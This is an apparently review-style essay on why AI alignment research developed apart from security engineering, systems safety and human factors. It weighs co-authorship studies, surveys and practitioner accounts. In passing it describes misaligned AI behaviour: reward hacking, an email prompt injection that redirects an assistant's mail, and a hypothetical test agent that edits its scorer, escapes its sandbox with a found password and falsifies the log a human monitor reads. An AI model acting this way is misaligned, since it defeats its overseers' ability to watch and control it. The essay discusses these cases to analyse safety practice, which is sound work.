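# The separation of AI alignment research from security engineering, systems safety and human factors

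## What the four fields do

AI alignment researchers work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when the systems do not. Three older disciplines also try to prevent harm from technology. Security engineers design systems that keep working as intended when someone deliberately attacks them. Systems safety engineers prevent accidents by controlling hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisation. Human factors specialists study work, tools and procedures, and design them around what people can perceive, decide and do.

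Alignment research developed largely apart from the other three fields. This is a claim about who reads, cites and works with whom, and counting citations and collaborations can largely settle it. A stronger claim is that the separation could plausibly allow a failure, which is supported mostly by argument and the history of other industries. The claim that it has already caused harm is stronger still and requires showing that a particular incident would have gone differently if the right specialist had been involved.

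Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the boundaries of a discipline affect what its members read, whom they work with, how they judge research and which experts politicians consult. One part of this is what sociologists call homophily, the tendency of members of a group to work with one another more than chance would predict. If security engineers made up a tenth of all authors on AI but only a hundredth of alignment researchers' outside co-authors, that would be a sign of homophily.

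### Alignment research

AI alignment research is the youngest of the four fields. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the phrase "AI safety" to worries, prominent from the mid-2000s, about hypothetical machines with general or superhuman intelligence. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* focused instead on accidents in the machine learning systems people were building. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit that paper with setting the field's early technical agenda.

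In alignment research, a failure is a model doing something that nobody intended, even if it scores well. The standard case is reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training or testing without doing the task as intended. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot whose goal is an environment free of messes and that disables its own vision so that it will not find any.

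Alignment researchers usually study the model itself, meaning its training objective, internal computations and outputs. They fine-tune models on human judgements of which outputs are better, and they study the internal computations directly (interpretability). They also work on supervising models that know more than the supervisor. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one way to test such supervision, called "sandwiching". The experimenter picks a task at which the model beats the supervisor but falls short of an expert, lets the supervisor try to get good behaviour out of the model, and then has the expert judge the result.

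Most of the evidence in alignment research comes from experiments on existing models. But alignment researchers also accept a good deal of theoretical argument about models that do not exist yet, such as the argument that a capable enough system would seek resources whatever its final goal was.

### Security engineering

Codes and ciphers are ancient, but computer security as an academic subject owes much to military funding from the early 1980s onwards, and banks were for a long time its main civilian customers. A failure in security engineering is a breach, in which someone reads, changes or blocks access to something the system's rules were supposed to protect. The unit of analysis is the attacked system, which properly includes the staff who run it and the customers who use it, since attackers will exploit them too.

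Security engineering starts from a threat model, a statement of who may attack, what they want, what they can do and what must be protected. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) mentions an attack that any threat model for an AI email assistant should include. A stranger sends the user a malicious email, and when the assistant summarises it, the email's text causes the assistant to send the user's mail elsewhere. The stranger doesn't need a password to do this, only the ability to send an email.

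The usual methods are threat modelling, attempted break-ins and defensive design, and the standard of evidence is the worst case. A fault that an ordinary user would trigger once in a million times, as Qi and colleagues put it, may occur every time once an attacker controls the route to it. They state the contrast as one between two optimisation problems. Reducing accidents usually means minimising an average,

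$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[L(f_\theta(x),y)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ for the cases its developers expect, and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong output. Defending against an attacker who can alter the input by some $\delta$ from a set $\Delta$ means minimising the worst that the attacker can do:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big].$$

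A model can do very well on average and very badly in the worst case. Much alignment training improves average behaviour, in that developers collect a large set of forbidden requests and train the model to refuse them. This training does reduce accidental harm, and Qi and colleagues think critics are wrong to dismiss it on the grounds that attackers can get round it. Security researchers, though, largely reject a defence after one successful attack.

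### Systems safety

In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) trace their approach to the system theory that followed the Second World War, which engineers first used in the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s. The approach defines failure as any loss that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of sensitive information.

Engineers cannot control everything that leads to a loss, so they work on hazards. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss in bad enough surrounding conditions. A release of radioactive material from a power plant is a hazard. Whether anybody dies also depends on the wind and where people live, but the plant's designers can do something about the release.

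Systems safety analyses the whole system because accidents can happen even when no part breaks. Leveson and Thomas's best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was meant to shut off the descent engines when sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but the sensors also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software's requirements did not mention this, and the programmers had set the software to start running early to even out the load on the processor. As a result, it shut off the engines while the craft was still 40 metres up. Engineers could test each of these components separately and find nothing wrong.

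In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an analyst looks for unsafe control actions in a system rather than broken parts. For the lander, the unsafe control action is shutting off the engines above the surface, and the analyst works backward to find what could cause it.

Another staple is defence in depth, the use of several independent safeguards so that one failure does not cause a loss. A pressure tank might have a lining against corrosion, walls thicker than necessary and a screen to catch fragments. Making safeguards independent is difficult. Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft with equipment for clearing smoke after a battery malfunction. The malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the equipment, so it could not clear the smoke.

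Traditional safety engineers produce evidence by calculating a failure probability for each component and combining the results. Leveson and Thomas distrust this method for software and people, whose failures are not random in the way the calculation requires. (The maker of those aircraft batteries had expected cells to vent once in ten million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.) In many industries, engineers present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a given system is acceptably safe for a given use. An engine manufacturer might list every hazard it has found, name the design feature that controls each one, and attach the test records.

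### Human factors

Human factors took shape around the Second World War, largely in military aviation, and studies the person at work. Specialists watch people do the job, break tasks into steps and run trials in simulators. As evidence, they want measurements of how realistic users perform under realistic conditions. The field treats a failure as a mismatch between the job and what a person can do, so investigators start from "operator error" and look for the mismatch behind it.

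A case from Leveson and Thomas illustrates the human factors approach, though they present it as a lesson in systems thinking (the two disciplines overlap a good deal). Pilots at an Austrian university kept breaking the rudder pedals in a flight simulator, while identical pedals lasted in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator's software left out the dip, and without that cue the pilots braked harder and for longer. Fixing the software was a better remedy than blaming the pilots, retraining them or buying stronger pedals.

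Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept an automated aid's output and to overlook what it misses. For example, lawyers have cited court cases that ChatGPT had made up. Overreliance is a related problem. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing its path. Tesla's first statement strongly emphasised the driver's duty to stay engaged. The US accident investigators acknowledged human error but also found that the car's design had allowed the driver to disengage from driving for long periods.

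### One test, seen four ways

An agent is an AI model given tools and left to carry out a task over many steps. As Rescorla explains, a wrapper program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with a structured message naming a tool, the wrapper runs that tool and returns the result, and this repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. An agent that books meetings will check two calendars and then send an invitation, and the user may see none of the intermediate steps. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment, such as a virtual machine with no internet connection, meant to keep a program from reaching other systems.

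Suppose a company wants to know how well a new agent repairs faulty software. It gives the agent a tool that runs any command inside a sandbox, a few hundred broken programs, and an automatic scorer. The sandbox can fetch code libraries from one server on the company's own network. An engineer watches a dashboard and can stop the run.

An alignment researcher would first ask whether the agent will repair the programs or find some other way to score, and would soon ask whether it can edit the scorer. The library server is easier to miss because it looks like routine infrastructure to somebody studying the model. It is a way out of the sandbox regardless of how the model behaves on average.

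A security engineer would start by asking who might attack and what they could reach, and would find that server in the first hour. But security engineers conventionally list outsiders and dishonest employees as the attackers, and they list the agent among the assets that somebody might steal.

A systems safety engineer first asks which losses are unacceptable and which states of the whole test could produce them. One such state is "the agent runs commands on a machine outside the test". Working back from it, she may find that nobody is responsible for stopping the run at night. She is likely to overlook how unusual the trained model is as a component. An analysis of twenty control actions is manageable, but it is much less so when one of them is "run any command" and the model chooses the command.

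A human factors specialist would ask what the engineer at the dashboard can see and how long she has to act on it. If the log scrolls past at forty lines a second and she has stopped reading it after three weeks of clean runs, he would redesign the display. He might not think to check whether the agent can write to the log. If it can, the new display could show her false information.

These blind spots are inferences from what each field normally studies, and a good practitioner in any of the four might avoid them. In this invented case, most of what each specialist misses comes to light with the first question another specialist asks. This makes it plausible that separating the fields causes harm, but it doesn't show how often.

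### "Safety" and "security"

People use the words "safety" and "security" in incompatible ways, which makes the four fields harder to discuss. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts malicious use of AI as a safety matter. Some researchers classify attacks on models as part of AI safety, and others treat AI safety as part of AI security. Chinese and Russian each have a single word for both (*anquan* and *bezopasnost*). Qi and colleagues note that this mattered when the United States considered what nuclear expertise to share with other countries. Safety techniques were easier to share, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses at home, so negotiators had to specify which they meant.

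Lin and colleagues propose separating AI safety from AI security by intent, with safety covering unintended failures and security covering deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. If noise on the line may corrupt it, she can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob can recompute to see whether anything changed. A checksum doesn't protect against someone who alters the message on purpose, since that person can compute a new one. Alice then needs an authentication code that depends on a secret key, even though the damage to the message may be identical.

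This distinction works for most purposes but is hard to apply to an agent that itself acts like an intruder. The agent in the sandbox, trying to finish its repairs, might find a password in a configuration file, log in to the library server and look around. Lin and colleagues would class this as a safety failure, because they put "misaligned objectives" under safety. They list only human adversaries under security, namely hackers, criminal organisations, state-sponsored actors and malicious insiders. Yet the company's defenders face something that searches for weaknesses and tries another route when one closes, and a checksum-style remedy will not contain it.

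The purpose of the classification was to select the remedy, and here it leads to the wrong one, even if it is still right in the sense that no person meant the break-in to happen. The label "attacker" does not fit the agent neatly either. The agent may have no wish to harm anyone, and people disagree about whether it "intends" anything.

Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security differently. They define safety as concerning harm that a system does to the outside world, and security as protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. The intruding agent is hard to classify under these definitions too, since it does harm outward, using an attacker's methods, from inside. Rescorla calls the usual line between safety and security conventional and somewhat blurry, and reports a working practice that does not depend on it, which is to assume that the model will misbehave, with or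 without an attacker, and to limit the damage it can do.

### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

Dobbe criticises AI safety research for concentrating on the model and its objective, because this focus cannot explain accidents that arise in use. His example is software that predicts crime. Its developers can adjust the model until it satisfies some measure of fairness, but police officers with discretion will still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police. Those arrests become training data for the next model. Changing the model alone cannot break this loop, so the analysis has to include the police force.

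Harding and Kirk-Giannini call a stronger thesis the "Engineering Conception": work belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies the distinctive methods of safety engineering to AI. They grant that much existing work fits. Research on badly specified rewards, for instance, can count as hazard identification. But they reject the thesis because it excludes research that nearly everyone regards as central, such as theoretical work on whether intelligent agents in general have reason to seek power. It also excludes conceptual work on what alignment means and proposals for licensing large models. They also reject it because they expect it to make the field worse at reducing harm. Funders would pass over work that did not look like engineering, and companies could claim to be committed to safety while ignoring that work. They prefer to count a project as AI safety research if and only if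 it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.

The objection about excluded research is convincing, because a fault tree cannot settle a question about agents in general. The prediction about harm is less convincing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare two communities that rank projects purely by expected harm reduction, one of which admits only engineering. The unrestricted community does better more or less by construction. Real communities do not know the expected value of their projects, and a shared method helps them estimate it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also list sociotechnical research among the work likely to be excluded, which is odd, since Dobbe's version of safety engineering is sociotechnical throughout.

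They also say that harms from autonomous agents have no analogue in traditional safety engineering, which is partly right. Leveson and Thomas account for software that issues a dangerous command without malfunctioning, as the lander's did. But the lander's software did not look for a way around its controls, as an autonomous agent might.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini are objecting to a definition. They acknowledge that some writers claim only that AI developers should apply the lessons of safety engineering, and their objections don't apply to that claim. An alignment researcher can use a method from safety engineering, such as hazard analysis, without being a safety engineer.

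## How far apart the fields are

No study appears to have counted how often alignment researchers cite, write with or work alongside security engineers, systems safety engineers or human factors specialists. The best measurements are of a related divide, between AI safety and AI ethics. These studies treat AI safety as work on alignment, robustness and the dangers of very capable systems, and AI ethics as work on unfairness, accountability and the harm that AI already does. They show how one might measure a gap between fields and how easily such measurements can mislead.

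### Safety and ethics

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) started with 102,329 papers published in twelve venues between 2020 and 2025. Four of the venues were general AI conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, five covered language processing, and three specialised in ethics or in secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they were not peer-reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same paper twice.

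To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords (such as "reward hacking") and 102 ethics keywords (such as "algorithmic bias"). The keywords alone matched too many unrelated papers, so a language model then read each title and abstract and judged whether the main topic was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. 2,874 papers matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both. Roytburg and Miller scored each author by combining the scores of that author's papers, and built a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

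The study measures co-authorship rather than citations because people who write a paper together have certainly collaborated, whereas a citation is a noisy, one-way sign of influence. It acknowledges that this measure misses researchers who read another field closely for years without writing with anyone in it.

A share of collaborations means little until one knows what chance would produce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of researchers belong to one camp and 40% to the other, and that everybody picks co-authors at random. The share of ties inside a camp would then be

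$$0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52.$$

So a study that found 52% of ties inside the camps would have found no homophily at all.

Roytburg and Miller found 83.1%. Among the authors in their network whose papers fell wholly on one side, 1,233 were in safety and 1,003 in ethics, for which the same sum gives about 51%. They also shuffled the labels at random 1,000 times and very rarely got a figure as high as the real one. Taking each camp separately, 73.5% of safety researchers' ties and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties stayed inside. (The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the camps counts once in the total but counts against each camp.)

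Some of the 83% comes from the method, though. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who write a paper together share part of a label. An author with only safety papers cannot, by definition, share a sampled paper with an author who has only ethics papers. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because the shuffled networks lack this built-in resemblance. Classifying people by something other than their joint papers, such as the department where they trained, would be better. The homophily is probably real, but 83% is likely an overestimate.

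Roytburg and Miller's other headline result, repeated in the abstract of the 2026 conference version, is that 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the camps. The detailed results are about authors, not papers. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. With shuffled labels the figure is 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration would exist even if the labels meant nothing. A few prolific people connect researchers throughout the network, whichever camp they are in.

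Other results in the paper suggest a milder separation than its abstract does. A safety researcher can reach an ethics researcher within five steps along the network in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random. An ethics researcher can reach another ethics researcher in only 15.0% of cases, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

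None of this measures the distance between alignment research and security engineering, systems safety or human factors, and the sampling would hide much of it. The instructions to the language model listed a paper on "traditional cybersecurity threats" as an example to reject. "Prompt injection" was a safety keyword, so a security researcher studying attacks on language models would have counted as a safety researcher, and "human-in-the-loop" was an ethics keyword. The sample also included no general security conference and no journal of safety engineering or human factors.

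*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) studied the same divide in the text of 3,555 papers. The sample included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, since much safety research first appears as preprints or blog posts. A language model rated each paper on two four-point scales, one for how directly its authors engaged with the other field and one for how far they combined the two fields' ideas. It gave 95.4% of the papers low scores on both. About 60% of safety papers never referred to ethics, and 75% of ethics papers never referred to safety.

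The 95.4% is hard to interpret without a baseline. A paper on mislabelled images has no obvious reason to discuss racial justice, and most papers in any field would probably score low for engagement with another given field. The ratings are also not very reliable. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored a subset by hand, their agreement with the model was only 0.48 on one scale and 0.38 on the other, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, but the two sets of ratings were then no longer independent.

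They also found, as a smaller result, that none of the 59 papers they classed as serious attempts to join safety and ethics dealt with robustness or resistance to attack, compared with about a fifth of the low-scoring papers. So even researchers who work on both safety and ethics seem not to study the topic closest to security engineering.

### Engineering work inside AI safety

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), a review by the same two researchers, gives a reason to doubt that AI safety is isolated from engineering. On 1 November 2023, they searched two large databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI, a variant of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a term for some stage of a system's life. The search found 2,666 papers, and following references from 11 influential papers added 117. They then dropped papers that were not mainly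 about AI, gave no safety motivation or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383.

They sorted the papers by the risk each one addressed. The table lists the eight types from the most common to the least.

| Type of risk | Example |
|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier learns from wrongly labelled data |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can inspect how a model reaches its decisions |
| System misspecification | Developers get the system's requirements wrong |
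| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from what people prefer |
| Unsafe exploration | An agent breaks a constraint while learning by trial and error |
| Adversarial attacks | Somebody poisons the training data to plant a backdoor |
| Changing conditions | A model meets inputs unlike those in its training |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent bypasses its reward signal to score higher |

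The largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms, such as classifiers that resist noise or attack. The next largest groups included simulations of safer agents and frameworks for finding weaknesses in existing systems. About 10% offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without tests. A later summary of the papers, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), estimated that about two-thirds proposed or tested ways to reduce a risk, and that only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with human extinction.

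Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of older work on the safety of technology. They compare research on agents under constraints to control theory, research on noise to reliability engineering, and research on attacks to cybersecurity. If they are right, AI safety researchers did not ignore everything engineers had learned.

But the review is better evidence of which topics papers cover than of contact between the fields. Its search terms included "robust", and much of the work it found is not alignment research. Somebody who makes a random forest (an older kind of classifier) less sensitive to bad data may never have met an alignment researcher. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out that the review also left out most preprints and the online forums where alignment researchers hold many of their discussions. They also did not check whether the people writing about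 attacks on models cited security engineers. Two groups can work on the same problem without knowing about each other, which is one way researchers end up reinventing each other's methods.

### Closer to the older fields

The evidence on human factors is more direct. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They asked about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews, behavioural experiments and fieldwork. The 32 technical researchers in the survey tended to value this research less than respondents from other backgrounds, and collaborated across disciplines less often.

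Research with human subjects is broader than human factors. It would include a survey about deepfakes, for example, which has nothing to do with job design. Bo and colleagues also recruited for their survey mainly among people who had attended a conference meant to bring the disciplines together. Technical researchers who avoid such conferences are presumably less interested in other disciplines, so the true gap may be wider than the one in the survey.

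When people do take part in safety evaluations, they often act as judges. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes studies in which human raters decide whether a model's output is harmful or truthful, but nobody examines how the model changes what those people can do, which a human factors specialist would study.

Testing an AI system alone can give a very different result from testing it together with its user. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who spots 80% of the hazards in a laboratory and an AI assistant that spots 70%. If their mistakes are independent, only 6% of hazards are missed by both (0.2 × 0.3), whereas a test of the assistant alone would show a 30% miss rate. The paper claims that benchmarks for agents largely leave out this joint reliability. The 6% is optimistic, however, because automation bias would make the researcher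 less likely to catch what the assistant missed.

There are no similar numbers for systems safety, only comparisons of methods. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, concludes that new safety practices for the most capable models often fit poorly with established risk management and may undermine it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) contrasts "upstream" work on general-purpose models with "downstream" safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people use it. It restates some upstream ideas in safety engineering terms to encourage dialogue. The perceived need for this translation is weak evidence that the fields are far apart.

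Another approach is to check whether alignment researchers have adopted habits that are routine in older safety disciplines, such as having outsiders verify a claim. In a pilot study, Navaie (2026), *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations in some depth. Navaie did all the coding himself and was proposing a code of conduct to fix the problem, so someone else needs to check the result. With only ten papers, his 95% confidence interval for the share with independent verification runs from 0% to 28%. Even if the result holds up, researchers can neglect outside checks for reasons unrelated to their distance from safety engineers.

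### What practitioners report

The remaining evidence is testimony. It can show what the gap looks like to people near it, but not how wide it is.

A systems safety engineer who works on autonomous machines and worries about existential risk from AI wrote in 2026 that AI safety and systems safety were growing further apart. The engineer and the engineer's peers knew of nobody in AI safety who was using systems safety methods in any meaningful way. Some AI organisations had been willing to talk but doubted that the methods applied to their work. The engineer blamed both sides, and said that many systems safety professionals underestimate how new the alignment problem is or refuse to recognise AI risk at all.

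The statement about methods is too strong if it covers published research. For example, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a standard systems safety method to the most capable models. The statement may still fairly describe what the engineer saw inside companies, where publications don't reliably show daily practice.

A security specialist who trains other security professionals gives a similar account. When asked what AI security means, these professionals tend to mention protecting their employer's AI tools, guarding laboratories against spies, and complying with regulations. Few mention losing control of a misaligned system. The specialist sells courses on the subject, and so has a commercial reason to describe a gap that training could close.

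Several of the technical AI safety researchers whom Bo and colleagues interviewed criticised their own field's methods. They complained that technical work reduces complicated harms to one number that a model can optimise, and one interviewee spoke of an "obsession with a single metric". The interviewees had volunteered to talk about research with people, and most of the 17 had some experience of it or something similar, so they were probably more sympathetic to it than the average alignment researcher.

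## Why the fields grew apart

One early proposal would have tied work on advanced AI to engineering from the start. In October 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who ran a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, presented *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* at a philosophy conference in Thessaloniki. He had been using the phrase since about 2010. The paper criticized machine ethics, the attempt to build machines that make moral decisions. Yampolskiy argued that people disagree about ethics and that a machine as moral as a human would still sometimes do wrong. He wanted a science of making intelligent systems safe, and he challenged researchers to build systems that could prove they were safe even after improving their own design.

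Until somebody managed that, Yampolskiy favoured confinement, an idea he took from security engineering. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson had asked how to stop a program from leaking the data it handles. Blocking the obvious outputs isn't enough, because a program can alternate between working the processor hard and idling, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern as a code. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Yampolskiy applied Lampson's problem to a superintelligent machine, which might find such channels by itself.

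The name "AI safety" caught on without much of the engineering. Adopting all of Yampolskiy's approach would still have closed only part of the gap between the fields, because he relied on computer security and mathematical proof, took little from accident analysis or human factors, and was writing about machines that did not exist.

### Founding questions

Early alignment research focused on what a machine far more intelligent than people would do and whether anybody could stop it. Examples include the work of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit set up in 2000, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Philosophers and mathematicians could start on those questions at once, but a thought experiment had no operators for human factors specialists to observe and no network for security engineers to examine.

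The order of events is well documented, but the evidence about causes is weaker. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting STPA, a hazard analysis method, while a system is still a concept, so the lack of a finished machine did not rule out hazard analysis. Some alignment writers also borrowed from security early on. In a 2017 dialogue on the "security mindset", Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, urged designers to base their case for safety on few assumptions rather than patch each attack they could imagine.

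The timing also fits this explanation poorly. From 2016 a growing share of alignment researchers worked on systems that people were building. If the founding questions had been the main obstacle, specialists from the older fields should have joined soon afterwards, but the practitioners' accounts suggest that few did.

### Money and recruitment

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, is the best-known study of how the AI safety field recruited new members and passed on its ideas. It describes a community that grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), longtermism (the view that protecting the distant future is a moral priority) and the study of existential risk. It examines four ways the community produces knowledge and finds recruits: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research,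 and prize competitions.

A student reads a forum, takes career advice from people who read the same forum, and applies for a grant from a donor who shares their priorities. A few years later, the student is giving the advice. This process leaves out safety engineers even if nobody excludes them, because a mid-career engineer at an aircraft manufacturer never takes part in it.

Concentrated funding strengthens the effect, because a field with few donors has fewer ideas of who counts as qualified. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was for years the largest donor to this work. In 2017 it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit.

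Ahmed and colleagues make a good case that the community exists and sustains itself. They did not set out to explain why it lacked safety engineers, and a qualitative study cannot show what the field would have looked like with other donors. Their account is also partly out of date, because AI companies now employ many alignment researchers and governments run institutes that test models.

The donors did notice a shortage of security engineers. In 2019 *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, by Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, urged people worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) to train in information security. So the network that may have kept security engineers out was also able to recruit them once its members saw a need. No equally prominent appeal for systems safety engineers or human factors specialists seems to have followed.

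### Where researchers publish

Alignment researchers publish largely on forums and at machine-learning conferences. Forum posts get detailed comments within hours, but a safety engineer earns no professional credit for reading or writing them. Conference reviewers usually want a new method and a score that beats earlier methods. Attacks on models suit these expectations much better than hazard analyses or operator trials do, because an attack produces a success rate that can be compared with others. A hazard analysis produces a list of unsafe control actions for one system, and a trial with trained operators may take months and involve a dozen people.

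If this is right, publication habits should have separated alignment research from systems safety and human factors more than from security. The evidence roughly fits. Researchers have published attacks on models at the main machine-learning conferences for over a decade, whereas work that combines AI and safety engineering has often gone to specialist workshops, such as one held alongside the European safety conference SAFECOMP since 2018. But nobody seems to have compared how often the main conferences reject each kind of paper, and safety engineers may rarely submit papers to them.

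### Training and hiring

Many newcomers enter alignment research through short fellowships, in which an established researcher supervises a project for a few months. Fellows learn what the supervisor knows, typically how to train models and run experiments on them, and companies then hire people with those skills. Each step is reasonable for the person taking it, since a team that mostly runs experiments on models has limited use for someone who cannot run them.

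David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and published an essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. He pointed out that OpenAI lacked specialists in aviation and nuclear safety, according to Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI*, a Polish account of the essay. The first of two changes he called urgent, as quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, was for AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields.

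Robinson is a useful witness partly because he did not come up through the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) places his background closer to Washington think tanks and reports that he was sceptical of catastrophic predictions when he joined in 2023. He is not a programmer either, although The Straits Times called him an engineer in *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. He could see who was present and how a launch proceeded, but he speaks as an informed outsider about what a nuclear safety engineer would have contributed.

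Aircraft makers and nuclear operators hire safety engineers partly because regulators demand evidence that only such people can produce. For most of the time AI companies were building their safety teams, no regulator required comparable evidence from them. That may explain their hiring more than intellectual prejudice does. David Robinson suggested in a WBOI interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), that government could make this kind of infrastructure an expectation.

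### Vocabulary

Even specialists who meet may misunderstand each other, because their fields can use the same word differently. To a systems safety engineer, "control" means the commands and feedback by which one part of a system governs another, as a pilot governs an aircraft. Researchers who work on "AI control" mean safeguards that hold even if a model deliberately tries to defeat them. An engineer who searches for papers on control will find both kinds and may not notice the difference at first.

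The concept of alignment is a deeper difficulty. According to The Straits Times, Robinson wrote that the industry had failed even to define it, and Talking Points Memo goes further and questions whether the idea makes sense at all. This matters to engineers because they verify systems against written requirements. If the requirement is "the model does what its users intend", someone has to specify which users, and what the model should do when their intentions conflict or they have not thought about the case at hand.

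The difference in vocabulary is probably more a result of the separation than a cause. Groups that work together develop shared terms, or at least learn each other's. But separate vocabularies then help keep the groups apart, because a literature search using one set of terms misses work written in the other.

### Confidentiality

All three older disciplines need access to what they study. A security engineer assessing an AI company's test environment has to see how the machines are connected. A human factors specialist would want to sit beside the person who answers the alarms at night. Outsiders cannot do either if the company keeps the details secret, so their papers tend to be general, perhaps too general for the company's staff to use.

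Several former OpenAI employees have complained about limits on what they could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage listed "more freedom to publish" among his reasons for leaving, along with independence and a wish to work on industry-wide problems. Mint reports that OpenAI recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information.

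These cases show that the limits were real and that people felt them, but not that the limits kept security engineers or safety engineers away. None of the three accounts centres on contact with those fields. Weapons makers work in secrecy and still employ safety engineers, by giving them clearances. A security engineer would also advise some secrecy, since published details of a company's defences help attackers. Confidentiality therefore explains why outsiders contribute little, but it cannot explain why a company has so few of these specialists on staff.

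### Reporting lines and structural secrecy

Inside a company, specialists may work in separate departments and answer to different managers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the effects of such divisions in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her book on the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986 after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. She found that engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules, though many people had concluded that managers knew of the danger and gambled. She also found that the organisation of the work had made the danger hard to recognise, which she called "structural secrecy".

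Structural secrecy can occur without anyone hiding anything. A large project divides its work, so each group sees only some of the warning signs, and a sign that looks alarming beside the others may look routine alone. Reports also get shorter as they go up. Engineers who have argued for weeks over a damaged seal tell their managers that the risk is acceptable, and the next level up doesn't hear about the argument. The people at the top often lack the expertise to ask what the summary left out. Safety inspectors have a similar problem, because they rely on the people they inspect for information.

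The same thing could happen at an AI company. Suppose a security engineer notices an odd login from a test machine and attributes it to a wrong setting. Meanwhile, an alignment researcher reads a transcript in which a model mentions finding a password, and records it as a curious case of reward hacking. Either of them would raise the alarm if they knew both facts. But they report to different managers, and the product manager who could delay the launch hears from each side that testing turned up minor issues.

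Showing that this has happened would require a case in which a warning known to one department failed to reach someone who would have acted on it. The public evidence about OpenAI mostly points to a different problem. Jan Leike, its head of alignment, said when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns*, 2024). Kokotajlo told Fortune that staff who worked on the safety of very advanced systems were being "increasingly marginalized". By these accounts, the warnings reached people in charge, who gave them too little weight. Vaughan treats that kind of pressure separately, as part of the shuttle engineers' work culture.

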